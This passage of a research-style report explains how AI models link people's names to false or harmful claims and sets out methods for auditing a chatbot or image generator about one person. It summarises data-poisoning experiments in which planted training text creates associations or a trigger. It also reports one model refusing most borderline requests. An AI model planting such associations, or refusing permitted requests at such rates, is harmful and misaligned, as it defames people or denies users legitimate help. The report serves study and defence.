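The gap has since narrowed. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on facts from Wikipedia. Of the facts it had evidently stored, GPT-5 recalled 82.9% when asked in the original order and 74% when asked in reverse. Letting it reason before answering cut the gap from nine points to two. In multiple-choice questions, reverse order was no harder for any of the 13 models, so they could recognize answers they failed to produce.

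In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) found that training on reversed text as well as the original also improved reverse recall. But *The Illusion of Latent Generalization* (2026) examined two other methods that improve it and found that the models seemed to store the two directions as separate entries.

"What is this person known for?" and "Who was accused of this crime?" are therefore separate tests. If the training text puts the accusation before the name, a question that starts with the name may not reveal the association. Staufer's score has the same limitation when the test sentences always begin with the name. With older or smaller models, a tester who asks in only one direction could miss an association.

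A test can also easily miss obscure facts that a model has stored. Gemini 3 Pro had stored 94.5% of the facts from the least-viewed Wikipedia pages that Calderon and colleagues used, but without reasoning it recalled only 63.3% of those. It had stored 99.5% of the facts from the most-viewed pages and recalled 84.6% of those without reasoning. So a harmless answer about a little-known person is weak evidence that the model has stored nothing harmful.

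### How planted text differs from the web

These experiments show that training text can create an association, but not that it did so in any reported case. The planted text is cleaner and more uniform than the web. Slocum's 40,000 documents all supported the same story, and language models wrote both those documents and the slanted answers about Biden and Musk. A real rumor circulates alongside denials, jokes and ordinary pages about the person. It also has to get through the filters that developers apply to web pages, which most of these experiments skip. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) introduces a way to estimate how much planted text survives that filtering, and concludes that such text could feasibly enter training data through public comment sections.

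Most of the experiments also alter a finished model. Fine-tuning puts the planted text at the end of training, where it makes up a large share of the data, such as 1% of the examples in Yan's experiment and half the documents in Slocum's. During initial training, the same text would be a tiny fraction of the total, and later text could weaken its effect. The evidence on whether the effect fades is mixed. When Souly and colleagues continued training on clean text, the planted switch to German slowly weakened. But when Tian and Rizoiu continued training on text that left out the affected countries, the number of false capitals rose from 121 to 146 out of 165 answers.

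The experiments that altered pretraining data and measured the result used gibberish or random tokens rather than claims about people. None of the studies planted a criminal accusation against a private person, tied a name to sexual content, or altered an image generator's training pictures. The number of web pages needed to create such an association is still unknown.

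## Tests of released models from the outside

Most people who want to know what a model associates with a name can only give it text and record the output, because they can't inspect its weights or training data. Researchers have done this many times to measure how much a name changes a model's output and which facts a model can supply about a person, but very few have counted the false accusations or sexual images that a model produces.

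### Early name-swap tests

Prabhakaran, Hutchinson and Mitchell (2019), in *Perturbation Sensitivity Analysis to Detect Unintended Model Biases*, ran a name-swap test on two classifiers, programs that score text instead of writing it. One rated how toxic a comment was, from 0 to 1, and the other rated its sentiment, from −1 to +1. The researchers took 1,000 online comments from each of four sources and replaced a pronoun in each with the names of controversial public figures. If f(x) is the score of the original comment x, and f(xₙ) is its score with the name n, their three main measures are:

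- score sensitivity, which belongs to a single name: the average of f(xₙ) − f(x) over all comments
- score deviation: the standard deviation of f(xₙ) across names, averaged over all comments
- score range: the highest f(xₙ) minus the lowest, averaged over all comments

The score range was 0.10 to 0.12 for toxicity and 0.36 to 0.42 for sentiment. The score deviation was about 0.02 for toxicity and 0.07 to 0.08 for sentiment. The sentiment scale is twice as long as the toxicity scale. Relative to the length of each scale, changing the name moved sentiment scores about 1.7 times as far as toxicity scores.

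Replacing a pronoun with a single name changed the average toxicity score only slightly, from a drop of almost 0.02 to a rise of just over 0.03. But small changes matter when a website removes every comment that scores above some threshold. Prabhakaran and colleagues compared the comments that the classifier would flag with the pronoun and with a name. Depending on the threshold, 10% to 40% of the comments flagged in at least one version were flagged in only one. Some of this sensitivity is justified, because comparing someone to Hitler should not get the same score as comparing them to Gandhi.

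*You are grounded!* (Shwartz, Rudinger and Tafjord, 2020) tested text-generating models, including OpenAI's GPT-2 from 2019, using first names without surnames. After the single word "Donald", the largest GPT-2 gave "Trump" a 70.8% probability of coming next. The probability rose to 99.0% when the text mentioned a CNN report, and was still 34.1% when the text introduced Donald as the writer's best friend.

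They then had each model write 50 continuations of "[name] is a" for each name on a long list of common first names, and used another program to score how negative the continuations were. With the smallest GPT-2, Bernie (0.62), Donald (0.59) and Hillary (0.55) had three of the four highest scores, while the average was 0.34. The model could therefore write more negatively about any Donald because it had linked the name to one politician. Politics doesn't explain every high score, since Alice scored highest with the largest GPT-2.

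The names also affected reading comprehension. Shwartz and colleagues wrote 26 short texts with two people in each, asked a question about them, and then swapped the two names. RoBERTa-large, a widely used model at the time, gave inconsistent answers after the swap in 9.8% of cases overall and in 34.6% of those involving the name Hillary. Training it on another set of reading exercises reduced these figures to 7.7% and 17.1%.

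Current models seem less prone to confusing people who share only a first name. Wang and Song also tested control names that shared only a first name or only a surname with a public figure. When the text gave no hint of the person's job, age or country, none of the three models filled in the public figure's details for these names. Sharing a first name with a celebrity also didn't make the models more likely to say they recognized someone. But these tests used full names and factual labels, so they don't show what a current model would write about someone called only "Donald".

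### Politicians' names in six languages

Elbouanani, Dufraisse and Popescu (2025) ran a much larger name-swap test in *Analyzing Political Bias in LLMs via Target-Oriented Sentiment Classification*. They put each of 1,319 politicians' names into 450 sentences from European news and asked seven models, all released by 2024, whether each sentence was positive, negative or neutral toward the person named. They did this in English, French, Spanish, Russian, Arabic and Chinese, which produced almost 25 million answers. They excluded sentences that a new name would make false or ungrammatical, such as those that give a politician's office.

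Their measure, inconsistency, is based on entropy, which is zero when a model gives one sentence the same label for every name and grows as the labels become more mixed:

inconsistency = average over sentences of H(labels across all names)

If a model called a sentence positive for 90% of the names and neutral for the other 10%, the entropy H would be 0.47 bits. Every combination of model and language had an inconsistency above zero. The models tended to rate the same sentence as more positive about left-wing and centrist politicians and more negative about right-wing and far-right ones. This tendency was stronger in English, French and Spanish than in the other three languages, and in larger models than in smaller ones of the same family.

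To find out how much of this came from the politicians' identities, Elbouanani and colleagues replaced each name with an invented one that suggested the same gender, birth year and country. The political differences mostly disappeared. Inconsistency fell, but some remained, partly because the models rated women's names slightly higher and Russian and other non-Western names lower. The remaining inconsistency would affect a private person about whom a model has learned nothing.

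Politicians from the same camp also got similar labels. On a scale where 1 means identical patterns, Joe Biden and Kamala Harris scored 0.90, and the socialist leaders Pedro Sánchez and Olaf Scholz scored 0.92. This is another reason not to rely on similar politicians as control names.

A model that labels a neutral sentence about a politician as negative has not defamed them, because it has not made a false statement about them. The harm would come from uses such as press monitoring, where thousands of labels that are each slightly too negative could make coverage of one politician look more hostile than it was.

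### Public figures in current models

Wang and Song ran a similar test on job applications in October 2026. They wrote applicant profiles that mentioned only hobbies and asked the models to rate each applicant's suitability for leadership from 1 to 10, based on the profile alone. Giving the applicant a public figure's name raised the average rating by 0.28 points for Gemini 3.8 Flash, which gave other applicants only 1.08 on average. The increase was 0.22 points for GPT-5.6 Luna, but it was not statistically reliable in the data set aside to confirm the findings. Claude Sonnet 5.5 gave almost every applicant a 5.

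A famous name can affect how a model rates someone else in the text. Adding a sentence that the applicant had once briefly met a public figure at an airport raised GPT-5.6 Luna's rating of the applicant by 0.19 points in a sparse profile and lowered it by 0.25 points in a detailed one. The sentence gives no information about the applicant's abilities. The test used the names of celebrities, and nobody seems to have repeated it with the names of people falsely accused of something online.

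The size of these effects depends on whether public attention to a person is steady or brief. In the texts that gave no hint of a job, GPT-5.6 Luna filled in the real occupation 30.7 percentage points more often than for invented names if the person had received steady attention on Wikipedia over the year, but only 7.3 points more often if most of the attention had come in a single month. The total number of page views made no reliable difference. A model's answers may therefore reflect less about someone briefly in the news than about someone who stays there, even if both attracted the same number of readers.

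The study also gives current error rates for direct questions about people. Each model received only a name and an instruction not to guess. For the public figures they recognized, the models chose the wrong category of occupation in 7% to 9% of cases, the wrong country of residence in 12% to 13%, and the wrong age bracket in 1% to 3%. In 3% to 5% of cases, they were wrong about whether the person was alive. Some of the country errors probably involve people who live outside their country of birth or citizenship. All these people have heavily read Wikipedia biographies, so the error rates are likely to be higher for others.

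### WikiMem, a test set of facts about people

Staufer applied his score to WikiMem, a test set he built. It covers the 243 properties that Wikidata records for at least 100 people, from occupation and blood type to "convicted of". He assembled 5,650 probe sentences, each with gaps for the name and the value. A property has one plain sentence and ten paraphrases, because a model may give the right answer to one wording but not another. A property also has 100 false alternatives, which are values that belong to other people.

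If the true value ranks first, the test also measures how firmly. The lead Δ* is the true value's score minus the best false value's score. Staufer compares it with the average μ and standard deviation σ of the same kind of gap for all the values:

strength = (Δ* − μ) / σ

One study tested models from 410 million to 70 billion parameters on 100 well-known and 100 lesser-known people. Llama 3.1 8B, a 2024 model, ranked the true value above 100 false ones in 38.8% of the wordings for well-known people and 22.4% for lesser-known people. Counting a fact as learned if any wording succeeded raised the figure for well-known people above 80%, but this looser rule also counts more chance successes. A true value has about a 1% chance of ranking first at random in one wording, and about a 10% chance of doing so at least once in 11 independent wordings.

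Adding true facts about the person, such as their citizenship and birthplace, before the probe sentence lowered the rates in every model. Extra detail can therefore make a stored fact harder to detect.

WikiMem contains sentences about convictions, but this experiment used only occupation, language, birthplace, citizenship and sex or gender. It therefore shows that the method can detect ordinary facts, but does not measure how often models link people to crimes they did not commit.

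### How the LMP2 audit works

WikiMem needs the probability of a complete sentence, which commercial chatbots usually don't reveal. Staufer and Morehouse adapted it for them in a browser tool called LMP2, short for Language Model Privacy Probe. Suppose Odile Tarnbrook, the invented reporter, lives in Hamburg and wants to know whether a model links her name with that city. The audit has six steps:

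1. She chooses a property from a list of 50 and enters the true value. The tool inserts her name into a probe sentence and cuts the value to its first two letters: "Odile Tarnbrook lives in Ha". It instructs the model to return only the corrected last word.
2. The tool repeats this with up to five paraphrases, such as "Odile Tarnbrook is based in Ha".
3. For false alternatives, it replaces "Ha" with 20 random two-letter beginnings, such as "Po". With one true value and five paraphrases, this makes 105 requests.
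4. To correct for the model's general expectations, it also runs the sentences with "This person" in place of her name and uses the result as a baseline.
5. It calculates an association strength for each answer from how often the model gave it and how probable the model made it, with more weight on frequency. It then displays the leading answers as shares of a total.
6. It calculates confidence, which is high when most of the strength belongs to one answer. If confidence is below 15%, it reports that it found no meaningful association.

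Some commercial models don't provide probabilities. For these, the tool counts each answer as one vote and discards it if the model gives the same answer for "This person". Staufer and Morehouse warn that strength and confidence are less reliable without probabilities, so comparisons between models need care.

The method's first step weakens the test by giving the model the first two letters of the right answer. For someone with blue eyes, the prompt ends in "bl", which leaves few colors to choose from. The random beginnings always contain a vowel, so they never include "bl", "br" or "gr" and are weak alternatives. The baseline should remove some of the advantage from the hint, since the "This person" prompt includes it too. The share of facts counted as learned stayed between about 53% and 54% whether the researchers used no random beginnings or as many as 50. The false alternatives evidently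 affect the result much less here than in WikiMem.

### Famous people and invented ones

Staufer and Morehouse tested eight models on the 50 properties, using 100 famous people and 100 invented names. They created the names by recombining common first names and surnames, then removed any they found to match real people. In most models, confidence was clearly higher for the famous people. The two groups overlapped most for Gemini Flash 2.0 and Llama 3.1 8B. Invented people have no true values, so the prompts about them presumably contained only random beginnings, which may explain part of the difference in confidence.

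The larger models were also more accurate. Grok-3 scored 0.54 and GPT-5 scored 0.47 on a measure that combines the share of answers that were right with the share of true values the model found, where 1 is perfect. The smallest open models, Qwen3 4B and Ministral 8B, scored 0.19 and 0.16. When Grok-3 named a famous person's mother, it was right 71% of the time, compared with 2% for Ministral. For religion, party membership and sexual orientation, the share of the larger commercial models' answers that were right was often above 80%.

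However, confidence can be high even when accuracy is low. For websites where a person had an account, average confidence was about 0.57, but only about 2% of the answers were right. Besides "+1" for telephone numbers, the models' confident stock answers included "ambidextrous" for handedness and "bisexual" for sexual orientation. Ministral was an exception, with confidence close to zero for invented names.

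When a model answers confidently about an invented name, it is giving a default answer, because it can't have learned anything about a person who doesn't exist. A real person with little public record may get the same default. Someone who saw "bisexual" displayed with high confidence next to their own name might conclude that the model had learned something private about them, although it gives the same answer for invented names. Consistent answers don't show that the model has stored a fact about someone, because a default can be just as consistent.

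Default answers would do more damage for properties that imply wrongdoing. The probe sentence for "convicted of" already states that the person was convicted and leaves only the crime to fill in, much like the leading question that preceded Gemma's false accusation against Senator Blackburn. A model that completes the sentence as instructed has to name a crime, even if the person is innocent. For "number of victims of killer", another of the 50 properties, the models could give the harmless answer "0", and did so about 80% of the time. Any higher number for an invented name would be a false accusation made by default. Comparing these results with those for real names would show whether the accusations were related to a particular person.

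### What GPT-4o produced about everyday people

In two further studies, 303 residents of 19 EU countries used the tool to test GPT-4o, a model from 2024, on their own names. Each person chose three properties and judged the model's answers. Overall, 45% of the model's top answers were correct, and at least 60% were correct for 11 of the 50 properties.

| Property | People who chose it | Top answer correct |
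|---|---|---|
| Sex or gender | 105 | 94% |
| Sexual orientation | 61 | 84% |
| Native language | 56 | 77% |
| Eye color | 54 | 72% |
| Place of birth | 39 | 38% |
| Occupation | 30 | 7% |
| Date of birth | 44 | 4% |
| Height | 47 | 0% |
| Number of people killed | 8 | 88% |
| Convictions | 3 | 33% |

The properties near the top of the table have few possible values or can be partly guessed from a name. GPT-4o did badly on properties such as occupation and date of birth, for which it would need a record of the person. This pattern suggests that it mostly inferred its correct answers instead of recalling them. Its answers were also correct more often for people who thought their name revealed their national or cultural background (50%) than for the others (28%), which suggests the same thing.

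GPT-4o was often right about uncommon traits too, such as blue eyes, which Staufer and Morehouse treat as evidence that it wasn't simply guessing the most common value, in this case brown. But the two-letter hint could produce the same result. Their other evidence for stored knowledge is a little stronger. When participants had seen the information online or posted it themselves, 61% of the answers were correct, compared with 32% otherwise, although people are also more likely to post about traits that are easy to guess.

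Some of the 11 properties in the headline figure had very few testers. Three people checked awards, and eight checked the number of people they had killed. Only three of the 303 participants tested convictions. In a separate survey of 155 people, participants had said they would be especially worried about a model producing their phone number, medical conditions or home address, but few people in the later studies chose to test such details. The audit therefore provides almost no evidence about output that could ruin a reputation.

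Participants considered only 4% of the outputs a violation of their privacy, and most felt neutral about what they saw. But 72% said they would want popular language models to erase or correct personal data generated about them. Many of them said the data belonged to them, while others mentioned misuse or errors. Participants had mostly looked at harmless traits, so they may react less calmly to a false claim that they had been convicted of a crime.

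The probes also work only in English and the Latin alphabet. Staufer and colleagues expect the defaults for invented people to differ in other scripts, so finding no demeaning association in English doesn't rule one out in another language.

### Few tests of false accusations

No published test appears to have measured how often current models falsely accuse people, across a large sample of real people. Several safety tests have a defamation category, but it usually doesn't measure this. *HarmProfile* (2026) includes requests to write a false and damaging story about a named person. *SafePyramid* (2026) uses situations such as writing a harsh restaurant review or drafting a letter demanding the removal of a rumor. These tests can show whether a model goes along with a harmful request or handles a borderline one well, but not whether it accuses someone when the user has asked an innocent question.

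The closest test comes from the developers of Apertus, a family of open models built by Swiss universities and the national supercomputing center. In *Apertus 1.5*, Xu, Turki and colleagues (2026) report that they checked the models by hand for defamation of private people before release. They imagined a user who looks up a real person and gets an answer that is partly wrong and harmful. They tested in English, German, French, Italian and Serbian whether the models would treat an invented lawsuit as real or produce a biography that identified a private person but was false in other respects.

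The models almost always rejected the nonexistent lawsuit, except in Serbian. In the biography test, they mostly refused to answer, and their other answers carried disclaimers or were too vague to identify anyone. Results varied widely between languages and between names. The developers concluded that the models did better than other commonly used open models, but they don't give rates or state how many names they tried. Without those figures, readers can't compare the results with another model's or tell whether "almost always" means 95% or 99.9%.

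A refusal also doesn't show whether a model has learned a harmful association with a person. During the later stages of training, the smaller Apertus model's refusal rate on borderline requests, some of which it should refuse, rose from 3.6% to 81.5%. A model that refuses this often may decline to discuss a private person whether or not it has learned such an association. For several other dangers, such as weapons, Xu and colleagues also tested versions of the models with the refusals removed, but they don't list defamation among these dangers. Testing for defamation in the same way would help to show whether the models had no harmful associations or only refused to answer.

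A large test using real people's names would be hard to do well, because researchers have to know the truth about a person to count an accusation as false, and that is difficult for private individuals. The test would also generate false accusations against real people, which researchers would have to store safely. Invented names avoid both problems, because any specific crime attributed to someone who doesn't exist must be false. Researchers can use them to measure how readily a model makes up an accusation when it knows nothing about a person, but not to find errors like those about Bernklau and Hood, which depended on true information about a real person.

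### Sexual images from prompts without names

For images, too, no published study seems to have given a range of current generators many real names, along with matched control names, and counted the sexual results. The inversion of CLIP with nine performers' names comes closest, but it didn't use an image generator. Researchers have good reason to hesitate, since the test itself could produce sexual images of real people. They have instead measured how often generators produce sexual images when the prompt names nobody.

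In *Erasing 'Ugly' from the Internet*, Dinkar, Jiang and colleagues (2025) generated 5,984 images with two open models, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large and F-Lite. F-Lite's developers had trained it on pictures they considered safe for work. The prompts asked for a realistic full-length photo of a man, a woman or a non-binary person with some feature of appearance, such as gray hair or a wide nose. For half of the images, a language model first expanded the prompt into a longer description. Sixty women and non-binary people in the UK then rated 1,200 of the images on several questions, including how sexualized each image was on a scale from 1 to 6. Each image received three ratings.

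The study found explicit content in 22% of the images, although the prompts hadn't asked for any. The prompts drew attention to people's bodies, so this figure doesn't estimate the rate in everyday use, but the result agrees with Wagner and Cetinic's finding that generators can sexualize people the prompt doesn't name.

The raters found images of non-binary people more sexualized than images of other people. Prompts with unflattering features also led to higher ratings, whatever the person's gender. The tone of the description (positive, negative or neutral) and its combination with gender each accounted for more of the variation in the ratings than gender alone. The largest gap between any two combinations of gender and tone was a modest 0.62 points on the six-point scale, and the raters agreed with one another only moderately.

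To isolate the effect of a real person's name, a test has to match the wording of the prompts as well as the gender. Suppose a generator made sexual images in 30% of attempts with an actress's name, 28% with invented women's names and 22% with "a woman" in the same prompt. Comparing her name only with "a woman" would show a difference of eight percentage points, but six of those would come from using any woman's name and only two from who she is.

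## How to test a model for one named person

Anyone who wants to know what a text model produces about them needs a few hundred answers, which now cost little to collect. Żatuchin (2026), in *Who Gets Named*, collected 2,400 answers from four commercial models, with web search requested, for about $24. Designing the test takes more care than running it. Suppose Odile Tarnbrook, the invented reporter, covers fraud trials in Hamburg and suspects that a chatbot falsely describes her as a fraudster.

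### Claims and control names

Before asking the model anything, Tarnbrook should write down which claims she is looking for and what counts as a hit. She could count an answer as a hit if it falsely states or implies that she committed fraud, was charged with it or was convicted of it. She also needs a rule for answers that mention an accusation only to deny it, for refusals, and for answers that ask whom she means. GPT-5.6 Sol asked for clarification in response to 66 of Żatuchin's 105 questions about Ireland, typically about which Dublin the user meant.

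Staufer and colleagues recommend a written specification that includes what the outputs can't establish, how much evidence is enough, and what the result is for. The purpose affects the test's design because one well-documented false answer may be enough to start a complaint, while an engineer looking for the cause needs rates and controls.

Searching answers only for a fixed list of claims can miss accusations that aren't on the list. Żatuchin had this problem with names. He first searched for the names of 939 professionals he had found on LinkedIn. None appeared in the 600 answers about Poland, but a program that looked for any person's name found one in 31.3% of the same answers. Similarly, if Tarnbrook searched her answers only for the word "fraud", she could find nothing even though the model had falsely accused her of theft. Somebody therefore has to read the answers and treat any unexpected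 accusation as a new claim to test on fresh answers, because something odd is likely to turn up by chance among several hundred.

She needs two sets of control names. The first is made up of invented women's names, paired with her job and city whenever the question mentions them. The second is made up of real female reporters with a similar amount of press coverage, to test whether the model also confuses other court reporters with defendants.

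Each set needs several names, because a model can mistake an invented name for a real person's. Using 19 controls of one kind allows a simple check. If Tarnbrook's name makes no difference, her rate of false accusations is as likely as any other to be the highest of the 20, so the chance that it is higher than all the others is at most 1 in 20.

Tarnbrook should use only invented people as controls for leading questions. The real reporters never asked to take part, and a leading question about them could produce a false accusation against them.

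### Asking the questions

Four kinds of question test different things.

| Kind | Example | What a false accusation would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Open | Who is Odile Tarnbrook? | Her name is enough to bring it up |
| Neutral | What was Odile Tarnbrook's role in Hamburg's fraud trials? | The model may link her to the trials but get her role wrong |
| Leading | Has Odile Tarnbrook been convicted of fraud? | Little, unless control names produce fewer |
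| Description to name | Which Hamburg journalists have been convicted of fraud? | The accusation can lead to her name |

Leading questions and other questions need separate counts. If 20 of 100 leading questions produced a false accusation and none of 300 other questions did, the pooled rate of 5% would match neither the 20% rate for leading questions nor the 0% rate for the others.

The last kind has no name to swap, so Tarnbrook can instead compare how often the answers falsely name her with how often they falsely name other Hamburg reporters. These answers may accuse real people who have nothing to do with the test, so she should replace their names with codes as soon as she has counted them.

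Each kind of question should come in many wordings and in every language people are likely to use to ask about her. On nine prompts with exact translations, the models Żatuchin tested named an individual in 36.7% of answers in English and 15.6% in Lithuanian or Estonian. Nine prompts are too few to establish that language made the difference (p = 0.074), and a broader comparison for Warsaw found the opposite pattern, with 29.0% in English and 36.7% in Polish. Tarnbrook therefore can't assume that models will name her most often in English.

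Software that searches for names also makes mistakes. It can miss Polish and Lithuanian surnames because their endings change with their role in the sentence. Żatuchin's first program couldn't match names that began with a letter outside the basic English alphabet, so it gave a score of zero to a car salesperson whom the models had named in 19 answers.

Tarnbrook should run every question with web search on and again with it off, and check that the setting worked. Żatuchin's first 600 requests to OpenAI went through an interface that didn't search the web for the model he was testing and gave no warning. He repeated them all, and even then 22.8% of the model's answers cited no source. An accusation that appears only with search on probably comes from a retrieved page or the model's misreading of it, while an accusation that appears only with search off comes from the model itself.

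Every question should start a new conversation, with memory and personalization off. For each answer, Tarnbrook saves:

- the exact prompt, the full answer and any pages it cites
- the model version and settings, including any hidden instructions she has added
- the date, time and language

She should also test her own name and the controls in random order. Otherwise an update to the model halfway through could look like an effect of the name. Żatuchin collected all his answers within two hours, so we can't tell whether his results would hold a month later. A second round later would show whether a false accusation persists.

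### Rating the answers and tracing the claims

Tarnbrook has an interest in the result, so two other people should do the rating. A third person replaces every name with "Person A" and shuffles the answers. The raters then apply the written rule without knowing which answers are about her. Details such as the title of a well-known article can also identify someone, so the third person should mask those too.

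When hits are rare, the share of answers on which the raters agree is misleading. Suppose each rater flags three of 100 answers, but only one answer is the same. They agree on 96 of the 100. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure, corrects for the agreement expected by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Two raters who each flagged 3% of answers at random would agree on 94.2% of them, so kappa is (0.960 − 0.942) / (1 − 0.942), or about 0.31, where 1 is perfect agreement. A value this low means the rule for a hit is unclear, and the raters should agree on a clearer one before they see which name belongs to which answer.

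Tarnbrook should next search for the source of each false claim, first with her name and then without it, because the event may be real and involve someone else. A page that makes the same false claim suggests repetition, although it doesn't show whether the model learned the claim in training or retrieved it. A true report with her byline suggests a role error, and one about another Tarnbrook suggests a namesake error. If she finds nothing, the model most likely fabricated the claim, but a source page may have disappeared or never been open to search engines.

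She should open the pages the answer cites rather than rely on the website's name. In Żatuchin's study, 7.6% of the answers about European cities cited a local business in an American town with the same name, such as Warsaw, Indiana. Some of those pages were on Facebook and Yelp, which also serve Europe, so the web address alone didn't reveal the mistake. Adding "Hamburg" to a question about Tarnbrook could lead a search to one of several American Hamburgs.

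Some claims are out of date but not false. If prosecutors charged a person and later dropped the case, an answer that mentions only the charge needs its own category.

### How many answers are enough

If a model makes a claim in a share p of its answers, the chance of seeing it at least once in n tries is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If a claim appears in 5% of a model's answers, a tester who asks 20 times has a 64% chance of seeing it at least once. To have a 95% chance, the tester would need to ask 59 times. That rises to 299 times for a claim that appears in 1% of answers, and 2,995 for one that appears in 1 in 1,000.

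Rates this low are common when a question gives a description and asks for a name. Żatuchin asked for the best estate agent, car salesperson or insurance broker in a city, and ran each prompt five times on each of four models, for 20 answers per prompt. Of the 939 people on his list, the models named 26, in 57 combinations of person and prompt. In the median combination, the person appeared in one of the 20 answers (5%), the lowest rate possible, so at least half of the combinations occurred exactly once.

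Even this figure overstates how repeatable the names are, because it includes a combination only if the name came up at least once. A name that the models produce in 2% of answers would never appear in 20 tries about two times in three. But the figure pools four models, and one of them may produce a given name much more often than the rest. The study concerns recommendations, not accusations. Its author declares that he sells services that measure how visible people and firms are to AI.

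If none of n answers contains a hit, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence (the "rule of three"). For 100 answers, that is about 3%. At that rate, if 1,000 people a year asked the same question about Tarnbrook, about 30 would receive a false accusation.

Now suppose that three of 100 answers about Tarnbrook falsely accuse her of fraud, while none of 100 answers about a control name does. Fisher's exact test asks how often chance alone would produce such a split. If the name made no difference, the three hits could have fallen anywhere among the 200 answers, and the probability that all three concern Tarnbrook is

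(100 × 99 × 98) / (200 × 199 × 198) = 0.123

They could just as easily have all fallen on the control name, so the two-sided p-value is twice that, or about 0.25, which is above the usual threshold of 0.05.

| Hits in 100 answers about Tarnbrook (none in 100 for the control) | Two-sided p |
|---|---|
| 3 | 0.25 |
| 5 | 0.06 |
| 6 | 0.03 |
| 10 | 0.002 |

A p-value of 0.25 doesn't show that the name is harmless. If the true rates were 3% for Tarnbrook and zero for the control, a test with 100 answers each would reach significance only 8% of the time, compared with 89% for a test with 300 each. Tarnbrook may also have reason to complain whatever the comparison shows, because three false accusations in 100 answers can damage her reputation even if the model would fabricate the same about anyone.

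All of these calculations assume that the answers are independent, but answers to the same prompt tend to resemble one another. Statisticians measure this with the intraclass correlation ρ, which is 0 when answers to one prompt are no more alike than answers to different prompts and 1 when they are identical. With m answers to each prompt, the sample shrinks by the factor

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

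Żatuchin found a ρ of 0.258 with 20 answers per prompt. This gives a design effect of 5.90, so his 2,400 answers carried about as much information as 407 independent ones. If the same ρ applied to Tarnbrook, asking ten wordings ten times each would give as much information as about 30 independent answers, and finding no hits would still be consistent with a rate as high as about 10%. Asking 50 wordings twice each would give as much information as about 79 independent answers. Żatuchin's prompts covered different trades and cities, so ρ may be lower for paraphrases of a single question, but new wordings still add more information than repeats.

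### Testing many names or many claims

A newspaper might test 20 of its reporters at once. If none of their names made a difference and each test had a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. Holm's method, which Żatuchin uses, keeps that overall chance at 5% or below. The tester sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the first with 0.05/20, the second with 0.05/19, and so on. The tester stops at the first p-value above its threshold and treats that result and all later ones as unproven.

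The first p-value threshold is 0.0025. With 100 answers per name, a reporter would need ten hits for the person and none for the control, because nine would give a p-value of 0.0032, which is too high.

A test for one person can have the same problem. Three claims, four kinds of question and two search settings make 24 comparisons. Tarnbrook could choose one in advance as the main result, such as false claims of fraud in answers to open questions with search off, and treat the others as leads to check with new answers. Or she could apply Holm's method to all 24.

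### Image models

Tests of image models need tighter limits, because the test itself could produce a harmful image. A tester should never request a sexual image of a real person, try to get past a filter, or run image tests on a child's name.

The safest test generates no images. If the text encoder is public, the tester can measure how close the name's embedding is to the embeddings of sexual words, then do the same for control names of the same gender and compare the results. This doesn't show what an image generator would produce.

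If an adult has agreed to a test with pictures, the prompts should describe something ordinary, such as the person giving a lecture, and the provider's filters should stay on. A program can run an NSFW classifier on each picture, save the score and delete the picture without anyone looking at it. The tester then compares the person's average score with the average for control names in the same prompts. A higher average can reveal an association even when no picture is flagged as sexual. Counting flagged pictures is cruder, since a classifier that wrongly flags 2% of harmless pictures would flag about four out of 200.

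Even a prompt that doesn't mention nudity can produce sexual content, as Grok's video of the singer showed. The tester should therefore start with invented names and stop if the classifier flags those pictures more often than its known errors would explain. The test should also end at the first flagged picture of the real person. This rule prevents anyone from measuring how often a generator sexualizes that person, which is reasonable because measuring it would require producing more of the pictures.

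### Who may lawfully test for sexual images

In the United Kingdom, such a test can be illegal even when it is well-intentioned. The UK government's *Delegated powers memorandum* (November 2025) explained that the law either blocked companies from testing whether a model could produce child sexual abuse material, extreme pornography or intimate images made without consent, or exposed them to serious legal risk if they did. Developers therefore couldn't check whether their safeguards worked.

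Since June 29, 2026, the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* has allowed ministers to create a legal defense for testers they authorize. An earlier version of the bill covered only tools for making child sexual abuse images. The final list of offenses also includes, for England and Wales, creating, requesting or sharing intimate images of adults. The Act doesn't protect testers until ministers make regulations, Parliament approves them, and ministers authorize particular testers. Ministers don't appear to have made any regulations so far.

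Ministers may set conditions on authorization, charge fees, and suspend or withdraw permission. They may also make it a crime, punishable by a fine, to break the conditions. The UK government's *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source* gives two examples of possible testers: AI developers, and charities such as the Internet Watch Foundation, which works to remove child abuse images from the web. The government's AI Security Institute (AISI) expects only a small number of organizations to qualify, according to its *Our approach to tackling AI-generated child sexual abuse material*, and is helping to design rules to prevent leaks, limit what testers do and protect their wellbeing. Both documents concern images of children, so it is less clear who might receive permission to test for images of adults. A private person checking their own name seems unlikely to qualify.

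The list also leaves out the new offense of making, adapting or supplying a tool for creating fake intimate images. A researcher who retrained an image model for a test might therefore need another defense, such as proving that they took all reasonable steps to prevent the model from being used to make such images without consent.

As of 2025, the United States had no comparable federal scheme, and federal law on child sexual abuse material had no general exception for safety testing. For images of adults, the federal TAKE IT DOWN Act of 2025 punishes publishing an image without consent but not creating one privately, though state laws differ. An American tester would need legal advice on both federal and state law.

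### Consent, storage and reporting

A text test sends the person's name to the provider, and a leading question also sends the accusation. Participants in the study by Staufer and colleagues explicitly agreed to share their names with the provider. Anyone testing on behalf of someone else should get the same agreement and ask whether the person wants to see the answers, which may be upsetting. The tester should also use any setting the provider offers to keep conversations out of training.

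Real people used as controls are harder to deal with. Żatuchin treated his list of 939 professionals as personal data under European law, although all of it was public. He relied on a "legitimate interest" in the research instead of consent and collected only four details about each person. He keeps the list in a restricted file that one person controls, and he plans to delete it by July 31, 2028, unless a new assessment justifies keeping it. If someone objects, he will remove their data and recalculate the affected results.

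He published a notice online instead of informing the 939 people individually, and he describes this as the weakest part of his legal case. A tester with 19 real people as controls would struggle to argue that writing to them would take too much effort.

Żatuchin published counts and codes but withheld the names and the text of the answers. Codes don't guarantee anonymity, because anyone can rerun the published prompts and may get some of the same names. For a test of false accusations, withholding the answers matters more, because publishing them could spread a defamatory claim to readers and to future models.

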